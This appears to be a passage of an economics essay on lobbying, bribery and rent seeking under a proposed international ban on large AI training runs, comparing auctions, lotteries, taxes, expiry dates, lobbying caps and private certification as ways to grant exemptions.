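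A firm that has to deal with one official after another is especially vulnerable to demands for bribes. *Bribery, Secrecy, and Communication* (2025) models such a firm and distinguishes bribes that officials extort from other bribes. It compares cases in which the second official knows what kind of firm it is, knows only what the first official passes on, or knows nothing. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would deal with its own government first and then with international inspectors. If the inspectors learned that the developer had already paid a bribe at home, they would have reason to think it would pay again, and they could threaten to reveal the first bribe.

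Rent extraction can be wasteful even though the payments are transfers. Firms that expect threats will invest less in assets whose use officials can block, such as a data centre that is useless without a permit. They may also spend money on lawyers and political allies in case they are threatened.

Officials may choose how large a rent to create. Elie Appelbaum and Eliakim Katz modelled this in *Seeking Rents by Setting Rents* (1987). Firms will give officials more for a larger rent, but a larger rent also gives consumers more reason to have those officials removed. Under an AI ban, an exemption would be worth most if nobody else had one. A corrupt Director-General would therefore want strict rules for nearly everyone and very few licences. An honest one might choose the same out of concern for safety.

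## Can better rules reduce the waste, or does it count against a ban?

People have less reason to lobby or bribe officials who have fewer valuable favours to hand out. In the estimate for a single training licence, five firms spend $20 billion competing for a prize worth $250 billion, and $12 billion of that spending is wasted. A better way of granting exemptions could lower the value of the prize, how strongly spending determines who wins it (the decisiveness *r*), or the share of the spending that uses up resources. Each method has a drawback, and some make a dangerous firm more likely to get the licence.

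### Auctions and lotteries

In an ordinary auction, only the winner pays. If five firms each value a licence at $250 billion, they will bid close to that amount, and the government will collect nearly the whole rent as a transfer. Firms then have little reason to lobby for the licence, because the winner keeps almost none of its value. *All-Pay Auctions with Different Forfeits* (2020) places auctions and lobbying on one scale, according to the fraction of the bid that a loser forfeits. The fraction is zero in an ordinary auction, one in an all-pay auction, and close to one in lobbying, since lobbyists don't refund their fees when a client loses.

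The drawback is that the licence goes to the highest bidder, who may be the least careful. Suppose two firms would each earn $50 billion a year from the licence before safety costs. If one spends $5 billion a year on safety and the other spends $1 billion, the careless firm can outbid the careful one by $4 billion a year. Officials could let only firms that had passed a safety review bid, but firms would then lobby the reviewers.

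Governments might also compete for the revenue. If two of them competed for $50 billion a year, with *r* at 0.1, they would together spend $2.5 billion a year, compared with the $4 billion the five firms would have spent on lobbying. Fixing each government's share in advance would avoid most of this spending. Under the MIRI draft, members of the Executive Council pay for the coalition's budget. If auction revenue replaced their contributions, the bodies enforcing the ban would have a reason to sell more exemptions.

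A lottery sets *r* to zero, but the cellular licence lotteries showed that applicants can still spend much of the rent on paperwork. If an application for the AI licence cost $100 million and firms could enter repeatedly through subsidiaries, they would keep entering until there were 2,500 applications, which would cost the full $250 billion. If each of the five firms could enter only once, the total would be $500 million. But a lottery ignores any differences in safety among the firms that qualify, and the winner could sell the licence to a firm that didn't qualify unless the rules prevented it.

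### Taxes and expiry dates

An 80% tax on the licence holder's profits would reduce the value of the prize from $250 billion to $50 billion, and the firms' spending from $20 billion to $4 billion. It would also reduce the largest bribe worth paying. But profit is hard to measure. Whether Anthropic made a profit or a loss in the third quarter, for example, depends mainly on how one treats stock-based pay. A cap on profits has the same problem, and a firm that has reached the cap also gains nothing by keeping its costs down. Neither a tax nor a cap would do much about lobbying by states that want a military advantage.

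An expiry date also makes a licence less valuable. If a licence worth $50 billion a year ended after five years and nobody could renew it, it would be worth about $150 billion today, and the firms would spend $12 billion trying to get it.

Yearly renewal doesn't save as much. In the simple model, firms that compete for a new licence every year spend as much in total as they would on a lasting one. They also pay for repeated applications, which at $500 million a year comes to $2.5 billion in today's money. In return, officials get a regular chance to replace a careless holder. If officials nearly always renew the existing licence, rivals will stop spending much to challenge it, but the holder will be as entrenched as before.

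Expiry dates would work less well for AI than they did for methyl bromide. Growers needed a fresh supply of the gas every year, but a trained model still works after the licence to train it expires. A firm could train a model in one year and sell access to it for several more, so a one-year licence could be worth much more than $50 billion. To prevent this, the licence would have to restrict use of the model as well as training. Scher and colleagues focus on training partly because controls on running models would be more invasive.

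### Closed lists and technical panels

A closed list of permitted activities that no one had the power to add to would leave firms no exemptions to compete for. They would instead lobby governments while the list was being written, and lobby for repeal afterwards.

A government can discourage such lobbying if firms believe it will resist. *Inside the West Wing* (2022) models lobbying as a contest between interest groups and a government that spends political capital to oppose them. The government can deter the groups from lobbying by committing its political capital first. If both sides choose at the same time, the government doesn't commit enough to be certain of winning, and the groups still do some lobbying. A closed list of exemptions would therefore prevent the most waste if governments made it very hard to amend, but this would also make mistakes in the list very hard to correct.

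Having a technical panel apply published criteria would make lobbying less effective without changing what the exemptions are worth. If this lowered *r* from 0.1 to 0.01, the waste would fall from $12 billion to $1.2 billion. The evidence that such panels work is encouraging but limited. Political spending had no measurable effect on exclusions from the steel and aluminium tariffs, though officials approved most of those requests anyway. The methyl bromide reviews apparently involved little lobbying between governments, but governments weren't competing for shares of a fixed total.

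An AI panel would have a harder job, because inspectors can check whether training code uses approved techniques but have no comparable test of whether a model trained above 10^24 FLOP would be safe. Published criteria would therefore help least with the largest exemptions, where a mistake could do the most harm.

The table shows how each method might apply to the MIRI draft:

| Method | Approval of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | AI Technique Whitelist | Carve-outs |
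|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | sell a fixed total of computation | unsuitable, since a listing isn't exclusive | sell to the highest bidder that passes a safety review |
| Lottery | useful only if permits are limited | unsuitable | draw among applicants that pass |
| Tax | hard to separate the rent from ordinary profit | tax royalties from listed techniques | tax most of the holder's extra profit |
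| Closed list | approve only kinds of run named in the agreement | allow no additions | remove the power to grant them |
| Published criteria | approve any run that meets them | publish the test for adding a technique | define "safe" in writing |
| Expiry date | approval already covers only one run | review each technique on a fixed date | end each one automatically |

The approval process for medium-sized runs looks easiest to improve. Inspectors already have to check the code against the whitelist, but Article IV also lets them refuse a run without giving a reason. Requiring them to cite a published criterion would leave less room for lobbying, but it would also make it harder to stop a run that meets every criterion and still looks dangerous. The draft's technical body could still order a pause if monitoring showed worrying capabilities, though firms would then have reason to lobby over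 pauses.

Additions to the whitelist would probably attract less lobbying, because any developer could use a newly listed technique and most would leave the lobbying to others. But a firm would have more reason to lobby for a technique it had patented, since it could collect royalties from everyone who used it.

### Why a cap on lobbying can raise spending

A cap on each firm's lobbying spending, which seems simpler than changing how officials grant exemptions, can increase total spending because it stops the stronger firm from outbidding the weaker one. Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) shows when this happens.

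Suppose a licence is worth $100 million to one firm and $50 million to another, and officials always give it to the firm that spends more on lobbying. Without a cap, the two firms spend an average of $37.5 million in total. If neither may spend more than $24 million, the second firm can get an even chance of winning, worth $25 million to it, by spending the full $24 million. Both firms therefore spend that much, and the total rises to $48 million.

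The stronger firm's chance of winning also falls from 75% to 50%, which is a loss to society if that firm would make better use of the licence. In this example, a cap below $18.75 million reduces total spending, a cap between $18.75 million and $25 million raises it, and a cap above $25 million doesn't change the average total.

With more firms, even a much lower cap can raise total spending. Suppose two more firms value the licence at $45 million and $40 million. Without a cap they would stay out, but with a cap of $9.9 million, all four firms spend the maximum, for a total of $39.6 million.

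Che and Gale's result depends on firms being unable to exceed the cap. Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein later showed that a cap has no effect if firms can exceed it at an extra cost that is the same for both. In a 2006 reply, Che and Gale found that total spending can still rise if the cap burdens the stronger firm more. A limit on donations does this when the stronger firm is better at raising money and the weaker one relies more on its own time and effort.

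The result also depends on how officials decide. In Tullock's raffle, the first two firms would spend $33.3 million in total without a cap and $31.6 million with a cap of $20 million. Pastine and Pastine's *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying* keeps the all-pay auction but assumes that the politician prefers one side's position. Under that assumption, tightening a cap that is low enough to affect spending always reduces the expected total. It also helps the preferred side. American inspectors would probably favour American applicants, so under the MIRI draft a cap might save money but also give those applicants a greater advantage.

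A cap could still be worthwhile where a developer faces a public group weakened by free-riding. Che and Gale point out that the cap could then improve the decision by giving the group a better chance, even if total spending went up.

### The argument against a central regulator

Some critics of AI regulation think no set of rules will keep lobbyists from taking over. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a central regulator would become a "legal chokepoint" where every interest group could try to influence AI. He is writing about a domestic regulator, but the argument applies at least as well to a single body that decides what the whole world may train.

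Ball accepts that companies can capture their regulators. He thinks this often happens without corruption, because officials talk to the companies constantly and depend on their expertise. But he worries more about groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies. They could lobby for rules that make AI less useful, such as requiring a licensed professional to review its work. Ball thinks elected legislatures should settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency. He concedes that almost any regulation carries these risks, but thinks they are especially serious when one agency controls a technology with so many uses.

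Under a global ban, these groups could oppose exemptions for products that compete with them. For example, a doctors' association might fight an exemption for medical AI and present its financial interest as concern for safety.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects regulatory capture by the largest technology companies, because they are well organised and have a lot to gain from favourable rules, while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. He would rely on general laws against fraud and other harms, which courts apply to all technologies. Ball doubts that this would work for the most advanced AI, because judges and juries with no technical expertise would set the first safety standards.

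Another objection is that broad rules written early may be hard to undo. Ball told 80,000 Hours that his big concern is locking society into a poor arrangement. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, accepts that AI is risky but asks whether a proposed rule targets the source of the risk or just gives policymakers a powerful tool to use against AI in general.

Ball proposes instead that government license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from all its clients.

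Competition between certifiers would weaken the chokepoint, but it wouldn't eliminate rent seeking. Certifiers would have reason to lobby for licences, and developers to lobby the commission that grants them. A voluntary scheme also couldn't enforce a ban, because a developer that wanted to train a prohibited model could decline to join. The threat of losing legal protection may deter carelessness that leads to fraud or property damage, but it means little if the harm is human extinction.

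### The reply from defenders of a ban

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also say bans are usually a poor way to manage dangerous technologies, but they defend this one because they think a race to superintelligence is even more dangerous and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. They argue that governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) takes a similar position, but would allow development once the risk was very low.

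The waste from lobbying is small compared with the harm these writers fear. Valuing each of 340 million American lives at $10 million gives $3,400 trillion. On that valuation, the $12 billion wasted on a single licence would be worth paying if the ban reduced the chance of everyone dying by one in 280,000. The most extreme estimate of the waste, $1.1 trillion, would require a reduction of about one in 3,100. These thresholds leave out the medical and economic benefits that a ban would delay, and that delay could cost far more than the lobbying.

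Someone who thinks a ban would reduce the risk by only one in ten million would value the reduction at $340 million and could reject the ban because of the cost of lobbying alone. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI is and whether a ban would work. Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025) is a debate in those terms about whether governments should ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

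### The race that a ban would replace

Without a ban, AI developers would still compete for rents, but by building models instead of lobbying. Much of this work is duplicated because several companies pay to solve the same problems in secret. Suppose two leading developers each spend $30 billion a year on research and training, and one could have achieved nearly the same results alone. The duplicated $30 billion a year has a present value of $150 billion at a 20% discount rate. If half of that benefits customers through lower prices and better products, the other $75 billion is waste, about six times as much as the lobbying for the licence.

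These figures are guesses, and the comparison makes the ban look better than it should. A losing AI model can still earn money, whereas a failed licence application is usually worthless. *All-Pay Auctions with Different Forfeits* gives repurposable technologies as an example of contests in which losers recover part of their spending. The race also produces new medicines and other benefits that a ban would delay, and some developers would still duplicate each other's work on permitted projects. But the comparison does show that rent seeking alone can't settle the argument against a ban, because abandoning the ban would end the lobbying for exemptions but allow the wasteful competition to continue.

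Limiting the race without stopping it might make the duplication worse. Che and Gale suggest that a cap on each firm's research spending could raise total spending and bring innovation sooner, for the same reason that a cap on lobbying can raise total lobbying spending. If the leading developer can't pull far ahead, weaker ones have more reason to stay in the race. A modest limit on training budgets could therefore speed up AI development, when a government worried about superintelligence would want to slow it down.

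### When lobbying succeeds

The more serious version of the critics' argument is that lobbying could stop the ban from working. Society would then bear the cost of the ban and still face the danger. Suppose a ban reduces the chance of extinction by one percentage point, which is worth $34 trillion on the valuation above. If lobbying has a 10% chance of winning an exemption that cancels this benefit, the expected loss is $3.4 trillion, about 280 times the $12 billion wasted on lobbying. The expected loss exceeds that waste as long as the chance of such an exemption is above about one in 2,800.

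Rules that reduce lobbying can do more harm than good if they also make bad exemptions more likely. An auction, for example, might save billions of dollars but give the licence to a careless developer. Spending that helps officials reject dangerous applications could be worth the money. If objections from public groups and rival firms lowered the chance of a harmful exemption from 10% to 9%, the benefit would be worth $340 billion, far more than even $20 billion spent on those objections.
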